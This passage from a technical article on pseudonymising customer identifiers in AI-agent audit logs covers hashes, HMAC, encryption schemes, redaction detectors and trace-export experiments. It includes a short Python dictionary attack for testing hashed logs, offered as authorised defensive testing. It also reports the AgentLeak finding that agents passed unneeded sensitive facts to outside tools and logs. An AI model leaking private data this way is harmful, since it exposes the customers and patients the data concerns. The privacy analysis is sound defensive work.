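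Slow hashing protects identifiers more when there are many candidates. At 9,900 guesses per second, trying all ten-digit phone numbers would take about 12 days instead of a third of a second, and trying all MAC addresses with assigned prefixes would take about 16 months. These delays would deter a casual intruder but probably not a determined one, who can rent more cards. They don't hinder someone checking for only one person, because the whole attack then takes a tenth of a second.

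### Truncated hashes

Another fix is to keep only the first part of each hash, so that several people share the same code. An attacker who finds a matching code then learns only that the person is in that group. *The Pitfalls of Hashing for Privacy* calls such a group an "anonymity set" and describes it as the best protection that hash functions can achieve.

Whether a shortened hash can be reversed depends on how much of it remains. Signal, a messaging app, once cut its hashed phone numbers to 80 bits to save bandwidth, and Hagen and colleagues note that every possible number still had a unique hash. Even if hashes were cut to eight characters, or 32 bits, the retailer's 50,000 customers would most likely still all have different codes.

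A 16-bit code has only 65,536 possible values. Each of the other 49,999 customers has a 1 in 65,536 chance of sharing Brandt's code, so on average Brandt shares it with about 0.76 other customers (49,999 ÷ 65,536). About 47% of customers share their code with nobody, so an attacker who has the customer list can still identify them. For most of the rest, the attacker gets a shortlist of two or three customers, and the amount or date of a refund may be enough to choose between them.

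An outsider without the customer list learns much less. Of five billion e-mail addresses, about 76,000 would match any given code. AirDrop devices broadcast a fragment of this length over Bluetooth, and *attack of the week airdrop tracing* (2024) says that it should not leak much information by itself. The fragment can still help confirm a suspicion that a particular person is in the log. If only 1,000 of the retailer's customers had refunds this year, the address of someone who had none would have about a 1.5% chance of matching a code in the log, so a match is fairly good evidence that the person is in it.

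How much truncation hinders the reviewer depends on the task. It barely affects a check that a refund went to the customer who placed the order, because the reviewer compares two codes in one execution and would miss a wrong customer in only one of 65,536 cases. It does far more harm to a search for repeat refunds, because the history of one code may mix the refunds of two or three customers, which can make an honest customer look suspicious. If the agent exposes a customer's address, the retailer may not know which of the customers sharing the code to notify. The advice for *FLAIM*, a system for anonymising network logs, is to use hashes only where such collisions are acceptable.

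A shorter code would hide customers better from colleagues who have the customer list, but it would make the reviewer's work harder. With 12 bits, for example, each customer would share a code with about 12 others, so a search for repeat refunds would be close to useless.

### Digests of whole payloads

The payload digest in Brandt's record is meant for integrity checks, but it also lets an attacker confirm a guess about what the stored messages say. *hashing pii does not protect privacy* (Cook, 2019) gives the simplest example, in which the hashed text is either "yes" or "no" and anyone can hash both to see which one matches. Longer texts can be confirmed the same way. *hashing phone numbers* (Cook, 2021) notes that if a file is known to contain German prose, any German text with the same hash is almost certainly the original.

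Brandt's full payload is fairly safe from this, because nobody is likely to guess the message about Mrs Lind and the hospital word for word, but short and formulaic payloads are easier to guess. Suppose the retailer removes the arguments of the refund call from the records it exports, but leaves a digest of them so that auditors can check them later. The arguments are a five-digit order number, an amount up to €200 and one of ten standard reasons. That makes 100,000 × 20,000 × 10, or 20 billion, combinations. An RTX 5090 could hash them all in about 0.7 seconds, or a few seconds if the text were somewhat longer, so someone could use the digest to recover the arguments the retailer removed.

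Tool results can be even easier to guess. If the agent asks another program whether a customer's message mentions a health problem, and the program answers only yes or no, anyone with the digest can recover the answer by hashing both possibilities. Digests also show when a payload repeats, without any guessing, because identical payloads have identical digests. *Fixed-Key Typed Audit Programs for Reinterpretation-Resistant, Post-Seal Claim-Local Auditing* (2026), which proposes sealed traces for agents that answer questions with tools, warns that hashes "can still be linkable identifiers" and should stay out of public releases when the identity of the source is sensitive.

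A digest can also remain in a log after the original text has been erased. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log for AI agents that erases old payloads but keeps every row. The log's integrity check still works after the erasure because it covers digests of the content, not the content itself. If such a log computes its digests without a secret, someone who correctly guesses the content of an erased payload can still confirm the guess.

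The retailer can prevent this by adding a random 128-bit value to each payload before computing the digest, and storing that value only with the payload. A reviewer who fetches the payload also gets the random value and can still check the digest. An attacker who has only the log would have to guess the random value as well as the payload. Once the retailer deletes the payload and every copy of the random value, nobody can test a guess. An execution identifier cannot serve as the random value if it also appears in the log.

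### A test for an existing log

A designer can test a log by attacking a copy of it, with the organisation's permission. The tester needs a file with the hashed values from one field and a file of candidates, one per line. For the customer field, the candidates should be the full customer list, because some insiders have it. This short Python program tries three common functions on each candidate, both as written and in lower case:

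```python
import hashlib

logged = set(open("hashes.txt").read().lower().split())
found = set()

for line in open("candidates.txt"):
    raw = line.strip()
    for text in {raw, raw.lower()}:
        for name in ("md5", "sha1", "sha256"):
            code = hashlib.new(name, text.encode()).hexdigest()
            if code in logged:
                found.add(code)

print(len(found), "of", len(logged), "codes recovered")
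```

A program that hashes each candidate identifier and compares the result with the codes in the log should take about a second on a laptop for 50,000 customers. If the log contains a salt, the tester should try adding it before each candidate, then try adding it after. If the codes are truncated, the program should cut its own hashes to the same length.

If a field contains full-length hashes, one match is enough for it to fail the test, because accidental matches practically never happen. The percentage of hashes recovered shows only how complete the list of addresses was. Truncated hashes produce some accidental matches, so the tester should repeat the test with invented addresses and see how many more matches the real ones produce.

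If the program finds no matches, it may have formatted the addresses differently from the retailer. To rule this out, the tester can ask the developer who wrote the logging code to compute one customer's hashed identifier on a computer that has only the exported log and the source code, with no passwords or configuration files from the live system. If the developer succeeds, an attacker can too. If the developer needs a secret stored elsewhere, the field probably contains a keyed hash, and its safety depends on who can access the key.

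Payload digests need a separate test. The tester picks the shortest payloads and the ones that follow a template, removes the sensitive value from each, and counts how many values could fill the gap. Dividing that count by 27.7 billion gives roughly how many seconds one graphics card would need to try them all. If the sensitive value is a yes-or-no answer, the tester can try both by hand.

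## Replacing plain hashes with keyed pseudonyms

A keyed hash stops the dictionary attack because its output depends on a secret key as well as the identifier. The usual method is HMAC. Krawczyk, Bellare and Canetti (1997), in *HMAC*, specified it to check that nobody had altered a message in transit, but it also works for pseudonyms. *Pseudonymisation techniques and best practices* (2019), a report from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, describes it as robust as long as the key stays secret.

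### How HMAC works

The formula is:

```
HMAC(K, m) = H( (K ⊕ opad) ‖ H( (K ⊕ ipad) ‖ m ) )
```

- m is the text to hash, in this case a customer's identifier.
- H is an ordinary hash function. SHA-256, for example, reads its input in blocks of 64 bytes and produces 32 bytes.
- K is the secret key, with zeros added at the end until it fills one block.
- ipad and opad are two fixed, public blocks. One repeats the byte 36 (in hexadecimal) and the other repeats 5C.
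- ⊕ compares two blocks bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ.
- ‖ joins two pieces of text end to end.

The retailer's software combines the key with ipad, appends Brandt's identifier and hashes the result. It then combines the key with opad, appends the first hash and hashes again. The second round prevents an attack on the simpler formula H(K ‖ m), in which someone who has the hash of one text can compute the hash of certain longer texts without the key.

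An attacker who has the log, the source code and all 50,000 customer addresses still cannot compute the pseudonym of any address without K, and so has nothing to compare with the log. Guessing K is also infeasible if the retailer chose it at random, because even a 128-bit key has too many possible values to search. Krawczyk and colleagues advise a key at least as long as the hash output, which is 256 bits for SHA-256.

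An attacker who is also a customer can still find their own refund in the log and learn the pseudonym for their address. With HMAC, this only lets the attacker check guesses at the key, which is useful if a developer typed in a password instead of generating a random key. The attacker could then hash their address with each of a billion leaked passwords. One HMAC takes about four times as much work as a short plain hash, so an RTX 5090 would finish in about 0.14 seconds.

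Anyone who has the key can run the dictionary attack immediately. They need to process the two blocks containing the key only once, so hashing the whole customer list takes about four microseconds, barely longer than with plain SHA-256. Some software stores the processed key blocks to save time, and Krawczyk and colleagues warn that these need the same protection as the key.

The choice of hash function therefore matters much less than who can use the key, now or later. Krawczyk and colleagues point out that breaking a message authentication method does no harm to messages that have already been checked. Pseudonyms lack this protection, because someone who copies the retailer's log today and obtains the key in five years can then identify today's customers.

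NIST, the US standards institute, has proposed withdrawing its current HMAC standard, FIPS 198-1, because it considers the text outdated and is moving it to another series of publications. The proposal is not due to a weakness in HMAC. Sönmez Turan and Brandão (2024) drafted the replacement, *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)*, which was not yet final in April 2026.

### Tokens and encryption

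Even the key holder cannot reverse HMAC. To identify the customer behind a pseudonym, the retailer has to hash its customer list with the key and look for a match. This fails if the retailer has since deleted the customer from the list. ENISA therefore considers HMAC less practical for organisations that often need to recover an address from a pseudonym.

Random tokens, such as C-41877, avoid this problem because they have no mathematical connection to the identifier. A lookup table matches each token to its customer, and an attacker who has only the token cannot compute the identifier from it. But the table grows with every new customer, and every server that writes to the log has to use the same one. The software also has to check that each new token is not already taken. If it drew 32-bit tokens for 50,000 customers without checking, there would be about a one in four chance that at least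 two customers shared a token. Numbering customers in order of appearance would prevent duplicates, but the numbers would show roughly when each customer first asked for a refund.

Encryption needs no table, because anyone with the key can turn the code back into the identifier. Most encryption adds fresh randomness, so the same text gives a different result each time. For pseudonyms that have to match, the retailer needs deterministic encryption, which always gives the same result for the same text and key. AES, the most common cipher, encrypts blocks of 16 bytes. An internal customer number fits into one block, but m.brandt@example.org has 20 characters and does not. If the software encrypted each block separately, m.brandt@example.org and m.brandt@example.com would get codes with the same first half. Counter mode, which ENISA mentions for longer identifiers, needs a starting value. Reusing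 the same value for every address would let an attacker who knows their own address and its code decrypt the beginning of everyone else's address. Encrypting the customer number instead of the address avoids both problems.

Format-preserving encryption is useful when other software expects a value in a certain format. *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin and Mouha, 2025) gives the example of a US social security number, which is still nine digits long after encryption. FF1, the method it specifies, also takes a "tweak", a value that need not be secret and acts as a changeable part of the key. If the retailer uses the month as the tweak, the same customer number becomes a different number each month.

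NIST approved two methods for format-preserving encryption in 2016, FF1 and FF3. Researchers later found weaknesses in both when the number of possible inputs is small, and a further weakness in FF3. Dworkin and Mouha's document, NIST's second draft of a revised standard, drops FF3 and requires at least a million possible inputs for FF1, a minimum that the 2016 standard only recommended. Public comment closed in April 2025, but NIST had not published a final version by March 2026, so the 2016 standard still formally includes FF3. A new log should use FF1. The retailer's five-digit order numbers have only 100,000 possible values, so the retailer would have to add at least one digit before encrypting them. It should also mark the field as encrypted, because the result looks like a real order number and a reviewer could look up the wrong order.

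Crypto-PAn, which Xu, Fan and colleagues (2002) introduced in *Prefix-Preserving IP Address Anonymization*, can replace the IP addresses in a log with pseudonyms. Suppose the retailer records the IP address behind each refund request. Ten requests from the same network could be a sign of fraud, but a reviewer would miss the pattern if every address became an unrelated code. Crypto-PAn gives addresses that begin alike pseudonyms that also begin alike. For example, 203.0.113.17 might become 91.44.208.130, and 203.0.113.80 might become 91.44.208.201.

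Crypto-PAn pseudonymizes an IP address one bit at a time. For each bit, it uses the key and all the preceding bits of the original address to compute a secret bit, and flips the original bit if the secret bit is 1. Two addresses with the same first 24 bits get the same flips in those positions, so the first 24 bits of their pseudonyms match too. The key holder can recover the original address by reversing the process from the first bit onwards.

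The shared beginnings also help attackers who do not have the key. An employee who finds their own request in the log learns that 203.0.113.17 became 91.44.208.130, and can conclude that every pseudonym beginning with 91.44.208 belongs to the same office. Xu and colleagues studied attacks that apply to every scheme of this kind, because they exploit the same shared beginnings that make the pseudonyms useful. Newer methods exist, but none is a standard yet. *Methods for IP Address Encryption and Obfuscation* (Barber and Denis, 2026), a draft revised in August 2026, defines four modes, one of which preserves prefixes.

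| Scheme | Who can reverse it | What the organisation stores | What a thief gains from the secret and the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMAC | Key holder, by testing known identifiers | Key | Every identifier the thief can guess or find in a list |
| Random tokens | Anyone with the lookup table | One row per person | Every identifier in the table, even of people not in the log |
| Deterministic encryption | Key holder, directly | Key | Every identifier in the log |
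| Format-preserving encryption | Key holder, directly | Key and any tweaks | Every identifier in the log |
| Crypto-PAn | Key holder, directly | Key | Every IP address in the log |

A leaked HMAC key therefore does less damage than a leaked encryption key if the thief has no good list of candidates. If the thief is on the retailer's own staff, who can get the customer list, the two leaks do almost the same damage.

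If the retailer loses the key or the table, nobody can reverse the old pseudonyms, and new records no longer match old ones. A reviewer can still compare the old pseudonyms with each other, for example to check that a refund went to the customer on the order, but the retailer can't use them to notify a customer whose address the agent exposed. A backup prevents this loss, but it is another copy that someone could steal.

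### Choosing how long a pseudonym lasts

An organisation can use any of these schemes to give a person one pseudonym for the whole log or a new one at intervals. Suppose Brandt receives refunds on 17 November, 26 November and 4 December. The table shows the first four characters of Brandt's pseudonym if the retailer uses HMAC with one key for the whole log, a new key each month, or a new key for each execution.

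| Record | One key | Monthly key | Key per execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 November, customer who asked | a3f1 | 5c20 | e81b |
| 17 November, owner of the order | a3f1 | 5c20 | e81b |
| 26 November, customer who asked | a3f1 | 5c20 | 09d7 |
| 4 December, customer who asked | a3f1 | b946 | 72ca |

With one key, all four values match, and a reviewer can see that the same person received three refunds. With a monthly key, the reviewer can connect the two November refunds but not the one in December. With a key per execution, only the first two values match. That match shows that the order belonged to the person who asked, which is enough to check that refund, but Brandt's three refunds seem to have gone to three different customers. Other details, such as amounts or wording, may still connect the three refunds.

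Pseudonyms could change even more often. ENISA describes a policy, fully randomised pseudonymisation, that uses a new pseudonym each time an identifier appears. In its example, two computers exchange five packets of data. If each address keeps one pseudonym, an analyst can see two addresses and which of them sent each packet. With a new pseudonym for every occurrence, the analyst sees what look like ten addresses. In the refund log, the pseudonyms for the customer and the owner of the order would never match, so the reviewer couldn't check even a single refund.

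The retailer doesn't need to store thousands of keys. It can keep one master key and derive the others from it:

```
November key  = HMAC(master key, "month:2026-11")
Execution key = HMAC(master key, "execution:" ‖ execution identifier)
```

Anyone who has the master key can compute all the others, but the November key alone reveals nothing about December. An investigator identifying customers from November therefore needs only the November key. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (4 November 2026) announces a revision of the institute's guidance on deriving keys because researchers have found security problems in certain constructions. A designer should check which constructions the revision affects before choosing one.

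Changing the key every month can hide patterns that span two months. If Moreau sends a friend five refunds in late November and four in early December, a reviewer sees what appear to be two customers, and a rule that flags more than six refunds in 30 days would miss them. The retailer could log both the old and the new pseudonym for the first few weeks of each month, but this would link the two months for every customer who appears in that period. It would be better for the key holder to apply the rule to the original identifiers and log only the result.

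Scope can also differ between fields. Moreau could keep one pseudonym for a year while customers get a new one for each execution. A reviewer could then see how many refunds Moreau requested, but not whether they all went to the same person. The retailer could add a comparison fact to each record, such as "this employee has already requested eight refunds for this customer", so a reviewer can spot the pattern without seeing a year's history of every customer.

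### Where keyed pseudonyms fail

HMAC gives m.brandt@example.org and M.Brandt@example.org unrelated pseudonyms because the capitals differ. If Brandt's address has capitals in the order system but not in the payment system, the refund will appear in the log to have gone to someone else. The software should remove stray spaces and convert addresses to lower case before hashing, and every system that writes to the log should follow the same rule. If a developer changes the rule halfway through the year, some customers will get a second pseudonym even though the key is the same. Internal customer numbers are safer because they have only one spelling.

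A replacement program can also miss some forms of an identifier. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, tested ways of removing identities from 240 simulated executions of data-processing workflows. The workflows' notifications contained customers' addresses in several forms, for example encoded for use in a web link or split across two fields. One method replaced identifiers with tokens but did not treat all these forms consistently. A matching program that could decode the different forms still picked the right customer from 32 candidates in 161 of the 240 executions. Keyed pseudonyms that covered all the forms reduced that number to zero. The researchers wrote the pseudonym software and the matching program for the same list of forms, so the result applies only to those forms, and a real agent may write an address in one that is not on the list.

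Another problem is that reusing one key in several systems lets people link records across them. If the retailer uses the same key for its refund log and for the data it sends to a marketing company, Brandt has the same pseudonym in both. Anyone with both files can combine them, and the marketing data may include Brandt's age and postcode. ENISA suggests using different keys for different sectors so that the same address gets unrelated pseudonyms. It also describes companies that share a key on purpose to link their customer profiles. A key leak at one of these companies exposes the pseudonyms at all of them.

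A key stored with the log offers about as much protection as a salt. ENISA recommends storing the key apart from the data, encrypting the key, restricting access to it and recording every request for it. Separate storage is not enough if the key also ends up in a backup of the whole server or in the source code. An AI agent can also expose the key. If the refund agent can read a configuration file that contains the key, the key may appear in a tool result and therefore in the payload. The key should be in a separate service that none of the agent's tools can reach.

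Such a service can undo the protection if anyone can query it. ENISA notes that an attacker does not need the secret if they can use the pseudonymisation function as a "black box", submitting identifiers and receiving pseudonyms. An employee could submit the 50,000 addresses on the customer list and compare the results with the log. At 1,000 requests per second, this would take 50 seconds. The service should accept requests only from the logging software, limit their number and record who makes them. Encrypting identifiers with a public key is open to the same attack if the encryption is deterministic, because anyone can encrypt a list of addresses and look for matches.

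The refund agent can also act as a black box by accident. An employee with access to the log could ask the agent for a refund in a neighbour's name, find the new record by its time, and read the neighbour's pseudonym. If each customer has the same pseudonym throughout the log, this reveals all the neighbour's other refunds. Using a different key for each execution prevents this, because the pseudonym in the new record then appears nowhere else. Limiting the number of requests would not, since one request is enough.

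### Changing the key

Krawczyk and colleagues advise replacing HMAC keys periodically, both to guard against possible weaknesses in the function or the keys and to limit the damage if a key leaks. They do not recommend a particular interval. For a log, replacing a key takes three steps:

1. The retailer generates a new random key and gives it a version number.
2. From a fixed time, the logging software uses the new key and writes its version number next to each pseudonym. Reviewers can then tell that an unfamiliar pseudonym may belong to a customer they have seen before.
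3. The retailer removes the old key from the logging software but keeps it in secure storage for as long as it may have to identify someone in the old records. Destroying the key earlier is one way to make those records harder to trace to people.

Each key change also splits every customer's history in two, so it makes sense to change keys when the pseudonyms would change anyway. The new key must be random, because if the retailer derives it from the old master key, a thief who has the old key can compute the new one.

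A new key protects only new records. If the old key has leaked, the retailer can protect the old records by hashing their pseudonyms again with a second key, so that a3f1… becomes HMAC(K2, a3f1…). It doesn't need the original identifiers, and records that matched before still match. Someone with only the first key can no longer check a guess against the log. Clinical trials commonly use chains like this, in which several organisations each add a layer. ENISA describes them as very robust, because an attacker has to undo every layer. But the second layer doesn't protect copies made before the retailer added it, and if the log is built to detect changes to old records, it will detect the rehashing too.

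### Getting pseudonyms without holding the key

In all these schemes, the logging software or the service behind it needs both the key and the identifiers. The retailer could have another company hold the key and compute the pseudonyms, but that company would receive every customer's address with the time of each refund. With an oblivious pseudorandom function, the retailer learns the pseudonym but not the key, and the company learns neither the identifier nor the pseudonym.

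It works because two people can each raise a number to a power in either order and get the same result. The retailer first converts the identifier into a number P, using a public hash function. It chooses a random number r, computes P^r and sends the result to the key service. The service raises this to the power of its secret key k and sends back P^(rk). The retailer then removes r, which leaves P^k, and hashes that to get the pseudonym. The next time Brandt appears, the retailer chooses a different r but gets the same P^k.

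As a small example, suppose Brandt's identifier becomes P = 3, the retailer chooses r = 4, and the service's key is k = 7. Both sides keep only the remainder after dividing by 23.

- The retailer computes 3^4 = 81, which leaves a remainder of 12, and sends 12.
- The service computes 12^7, which leaves 16, and returns 16.
- The retailer raises 16 to the power of 3, which leaves 2. The power of 3 cancels r because 4 × 3 = 12, and the powers of 3 repeat after every 11 steps, so the twelfth is the same as the first.
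- Computing 3^7 directly also leaves 2, so the result is correct.

The service receives only 12, which could have come from a different customer with a different r. With numbers this small, anyone could find the key by trying every possibility. Real systems use groups so large that finding k from P and P^k is impractical.

The retailer can still run a dictionary attack by requesting the pseudonym of every customer, but it has to send a separate request for each one. At a limit of 500 requests a day, 50,000 customers would take 100 days. The service can count requests but cannot read the identifiers in them, so it would not detect an employee looking up a single neighbour. The service must not receive a copy of the log, because it has the key and could compute the pseudonyms of any addresses it has and compare them with the log, without being slowed by the request limit.

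This arrangement also makes the log depend on another organisation. If the key service is unavailable, the retailer has to delay refunds, hold the identifiers in a queue until the service is back, or write records without a customer pseudonym. The retailer could save the pseudonyms of regular customers to make fewer requests, but anyone who copied the resulting lookup table could identify those customers without the key.

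## Redacting prompts and tool calls, and measuring what is lost

A pseudonym protects people only where the software inserts it, however well the organisation guards its key. The retailer can easily put pseudonyms in the customer and employee fields of its audit record. But Brandt's name and address also appear in the payload: in Moreau's request, the order lookup, the arguments of later tool calls and the confirmation sent to Brandt.

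### Where identifiers recur

If the confirmation contains a link to a page that shows the refund's progress, Brandt's address could appear in five forms within a single trace.

| Place in the trace | Form |
|---|---|
| Customer field | m.brandt@example.org |
| Link in the confirmation | ?user=m.brandt%40example.org |
| Message header, in base64 | bS5icmFuZHRAZXhhbXBsZS5vcmc= |
| Two separate fields | m.brandt and example.org |
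| The agent's closing note | m.brandt at example dot org |

Base64 is a common way to write data using only letters, digits and a few symbols, and anyone can decode it without a key. A program that replaces only exact copies of the address would change the first row and miss the other four.

A trace can also reveal private facts without containing any identifier. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) presents 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and business. A typical scenario had 29 sensitive facts, but the agent needed only three for its task. In a sample of 100 scenarios for each of five models, agents sent unneeded sensitive facts to outside tools in 62% to 86% of cases. These facts appeared in logs more often, because logs included the model's reasoning. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, they appeared in 74% of tool inputs and 85% of logs. The models date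 from 2024, so these rates may not hold for current ones.

Of the leaks that El Yagoubi and colleagues found, 82% were paraphrases, such as a diagnostic code rewritten as a remark that the patient was being treated for diabetes. On a test set of 1,000 trace segments, searching for planted markers and known formats caught 18% of the leaks. Adding a language model as a judge raised this to 93%.

### Deleting fields and matching patterns

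The simplest way to redact a trace is to delete whole fields. OpenTelemetry's *Handling sensitive data* describes how the OpenTelemetry Collector, which processes traces on their way to storage, can delete named fields or keep only those on an approved list. An approved list is safer because a field added by a software update is deleted until someone approves it. The document also shows how to replace a user's identifier with its SHA-256 hash, but warns that such plain hashes can be reversible.

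Field deletion works only if the designer knows which fields contain personal data. Deleting the customer field, for example, does not remove a customer's name from the arguments of a tool call.

Pattern rules instead search all the text for strings of a certain shape. A rule for e-mail addresses might look like this:

```
[A-Za-z0-9._%+-]+@[A-Za-z0-9.-]+\.[A-Za-z]{2,}
```

The rule matches a run of permitted characters, an @ sign, a domain name, a dot and at least two letters. It finds email addresses in any field, including those of people the retailer has never dealt with. But it finds only the first of the five forms in the table, because the others contain no @ sign. Names and remarks about illness have no fixed shape for such a rule to match.

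Many tools replace every email address with the same placeholder, such as [EMAIL]. If the requester and the owner of the order both become [EMAIL], a reviewer can't tell whether they are the same person.

### How trained detectors work and what they miss

A trained detector uses a model that has learned from labelled texts which words are likely to be names or places. Presidio, the program AudAgent uses to label personal data, combines such a model with pattern rules. According to Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer*, it runs a set of "recognizers" over the text:

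1. A language-processing model, by default one called spaCy, splits the text into words and marks likely names of people and places.
2. Pattern recognizers look for fixed formats. Some also validate what they find, for example with the check digit of a card number.
3. Another component looks at the surrounding words. A number after the word "phone" is more likely to be a telephone number.
4. Presidio returns the type, position and confidence score of each item it has found.

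Users of Microsoft's *Presidio* set the minimum score at which text is treated as personal data. A low minimum removes more harmless text, while a high one leaves more personal data in place. Its FAQ gives the example of a driving licence number, which could be any nine-digit number. Microsoft warns that there is "no guarantee that Presidio will find all sensitive information" and advises users to add other protections.

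Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested how well detectors work on untidy writing. They generated 100 well-formatted texts and 560 with typing errors, missing punctuation, slang, abbreviations or mixed languages, much like customers' messages to a shop. The table shows the share of items that Presidio and Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, found and labelled correctly.

| Type of data | Presidio, tidy | Presidio, messy | Qwen, tidy | Qwen, messy |
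|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names of people | 97% | 95% | 73% | 78% |
| Places | 73% | 46% | 94% | 47% |
| E-mail addresses | 100% | 95% | 100% | 94% |
| Telephone numbers | 80% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| Card numbers | 90% | 70% | 100% | 54% |
| US social security numbers | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% |

Some of these errors would do no harm in redaction. Qwen often labelled card numbers as social security numbers and treated towns as part of a street address. The test counts both as misses, but a tool that deletes everything it finds would still have removed them. The place names were invented, such as "Salaston", which probably made them harder to recognise than real ones. However, the figures are too favourable in counting an item as found even if the detector marked only part of it, since a redacted log could then still show half a name.

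False alarms can also damage an audit log. Presidio mistook isolated numbers such as 79327 for dates, and only 49% of the items it labelled as dates of birth in the messy texts were dates of birth. The retailer's order numbers also have five digits, so Presidio could mistake 88213 for a date and delete it from the trace. A reviewer could then no longer check whether the agent had opened the right order.

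Zafar and Nowaczyk propose running all three kinds of detector together, since they tend to miss different items, but have not tested the combination. It would probably find more personal data and also delete more harmless text. *REDACT* (2026), a collection of test texts covering 51 types of personal data in 25 languages, notes that detectors with high overall scores often fail severely on single types. A designer should therefore test any detector on the languages and types of data in the log.

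Even if redaction removed every name, including "Mrs Lind", Brandt's message would still refer to a neighbour at number 14 and a stay in hospital.

### Fifteen exports of the same executions

Detection rates do not show whether a reviewer can still use what remains. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Xu and colleagues measured repair and disclosure on the same executions. They wrote three workflows that process invented customers' data. One converts files, one reconciles customers' totals in a database, and one adds up transactions for a report. The main test had 240 executions, 30 with no fault and 210 with one of seven planted faults, such as reading only part of the data, changing amounts or selecting the wrong customer's records.

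They then prepared 15 exports of each trace. An export is a version of a trace for someone else to read, and each of the 15 followed a different policy on what to remove. Every export went through two tests:

- In the repair test, a diagnostic program reads the export and may change up to two settings at one stage of the workflow. A trusted program with access to the original data applies the change to a copy, reruns the workflow and compares the output with the correct one.
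- In the identification test, a matching program searches the export for the identifiers of 32 candidate customers, including encoded and spelled-out forms. It succeeds if the customer in the request has the highest score and no other candidate ties with them.

In one execution, the request was for customer A's records, but the workflow's filter selected customer B. The output contained 16 of B's records instead of A's 64. The table shows this case in five exports.

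| Export | Evidence about ownership | Output after the test | Result of matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | The request is for A, the records are B's | A's 64 records | A ties with two others |
| Pattern rules | Placeholders for both customers | B's 16 records | A alone comes first |
| Field deletion | No requested customer or record owner | B's 16 records | A ties with B |
| Comparison facts | No record belongs to the requested customer | A's 64 records | No match |
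| Pseudonyms per execution | Request and records have different pseudonyms | A's 64 records | No match |

The diagnostic program can correct this fault without learning who A is. It sets the filter to "requested", and the trusted program looks up the customer in the original request. When pattern rules or field deletion were used to redact the export, the diagnostic program had no evidence of a mismatch and changed nothing. Yet both of those exports still contained A's encoded e-mail address in a notification, and the matching program decoded it.

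The same thing happened across the whole test. In the next table, "exposed" means the matching program found the requested customer's complete identifier or address, even if other customers tied with that customer.

| Export | Correct output, of 210 faulty executions | Customer uniquely identified, of 240 | Customer exposed, of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | 210 | 65 | 240 |
| Pattern rules (regex) | 140 | 225 | 163 |
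| Field deletion (schema) | 140 | 221 | 226 |
| Presidio, default settings | 184 | 202 | 235 |
| Metadata only | 115 | 0 | 0 |
| Comparison facts | 210 | 0 | 0 |
| Pseudonyms per execution | 210 | 0 | 0 |

A program that never changed anything would score 20 in the first column, because 20 of the faults left the output correct. Xu and colleagues added the Presidio and pseudonym exports after the original test, using the same executions.

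Redaction with pattern rules prevented 70 repairs. In 60 of these cases, the output contained another customer's records, alone or mixed with the right ones, and the program could detect this only by comparing the records' owners. The other ten were faults in the file workflow that changed amounts. To find them, the program had to add up the requested customer's original records, which it could not pick out after redaction removed the identifier.

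The customers remained identifiable because the redaction rules left traces of them elsewhere, such as in transaction keys, filter arguments and tables without column labels. In at least 62 executions no complete identifier survived, but a fragment, such as the part of an email address before the @ sign, was enough to rank the right customer first. A simpler matching program, which did not convert spelled-out addresses back to their usual form, identified only 49 customers from the same exports. A retailer that checks its redaction with an ordinary text search could therefore greatly overestimate how well it protects customers.

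The test undercounts the customers who can be identified from raw traces because of the way it counts ties. This is why the second column shows 65 customers identified from raw traces and 225 from redacted ones. A raw trace often also contains the identifiers of two other customers, and the matching program ignores which field an identifier comes from. Pattern rules removed many of these competing identifiers, leaving the requested customer as the only good match. A person reading the raw trace could identify the customer from the request.

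Presidio allowed more repairs than pattern rules because it left more identifiers in place. The same identifiers exposed the customer in 235 executions.

The metadata-only export kept counts, settings, error messages and digests but none of the content. The program used it to detect 115 of the 120 faults in the workflow's structure, such as incomplete reads, but detected none of the 60 ownership faults. This export may be enough for a reviewer who only wants to know whether an agent skipped a step or stopped early.

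### Comparison facts and pseudonyms

Only two exports kept all 210 repairs and hid the customer from the matching program, and both preserve comparisons. Pseudonyms let the reader make the comparison, while for comparison facts the exporting software makes it and passes on only the result. At each stage of the workflow, Xu and colleagues recorded whether all, some or none of the records belonged to the requested customer, the number of different owners, the number of negative amounts, and whether all amounts were in whole dollars. Between stages they recorded whether the number of transactions had stayed the same and whether the total had risen, fallen, changed sign or changed by a factor of 100.

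The retailer could export similar facts for Brandt's refund: the order belongs to the customer who asked, the payment went to the card used for the order, and the refund did not exceed the price.

The perfect score for comparison facts is open to doubt because the diagnostic program looked for the same kinds of mismatch that the facts describe, so it had exactly the information it needed. Xu and colleagues therefore wrote a second program that lists the permitted changes, keeps those that would explain every problem it has observed, and acts only if one is clearly best. They tested it on 42 other faulty executions. It produced the correct output in all 42 with raw traces and with pseudonyms, in 39 with comparison facts, and in 28 after pattern rules or field deletion. They had decided beforehand to accept a loss of at most two, so comparison facts narrowly failed.

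In two of the three lost cases, the file used the wrong character to separate its columns. The export included the resulting error message but not the setting that caused it. In the third, a wrong-customer fault, the facts correctly showed equal numbers of transactions with different totals. In the researchers' reconstruction, the program inferred that it had to correct the amounts as well as the customer, found two equally good plans and chose neither. The raw and pseudonymised traces kept the transaction numbers, which showed that the transactions were different, so the program ignored the totals.

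Comparison facts work for questions the designer foresaw. If the retailer later suspects that several customers who received refunds share a delivery address, the existing facts won't help, but consistent pseudonyms for addresses would. The retailer can compute new facts only while it still has the original payloads.

The zeros for identification, as noted earlier, apply only to the identifier formats on the researchers' list.

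### Linking executions and counting rows

An attacker who cannot name a customer may still be able to tell that two traces concern the same customer. Xu and colleagues tested this with a program that rates how similar two exports are. Each score below is the probability that the program rates a pair that shares a customer and input data as more similar than a pair that doesn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

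| Export | File workflow | Reconciliation | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudonyms, one key throughout | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pseudonyms, key per execution | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Comparison facts | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.66 |

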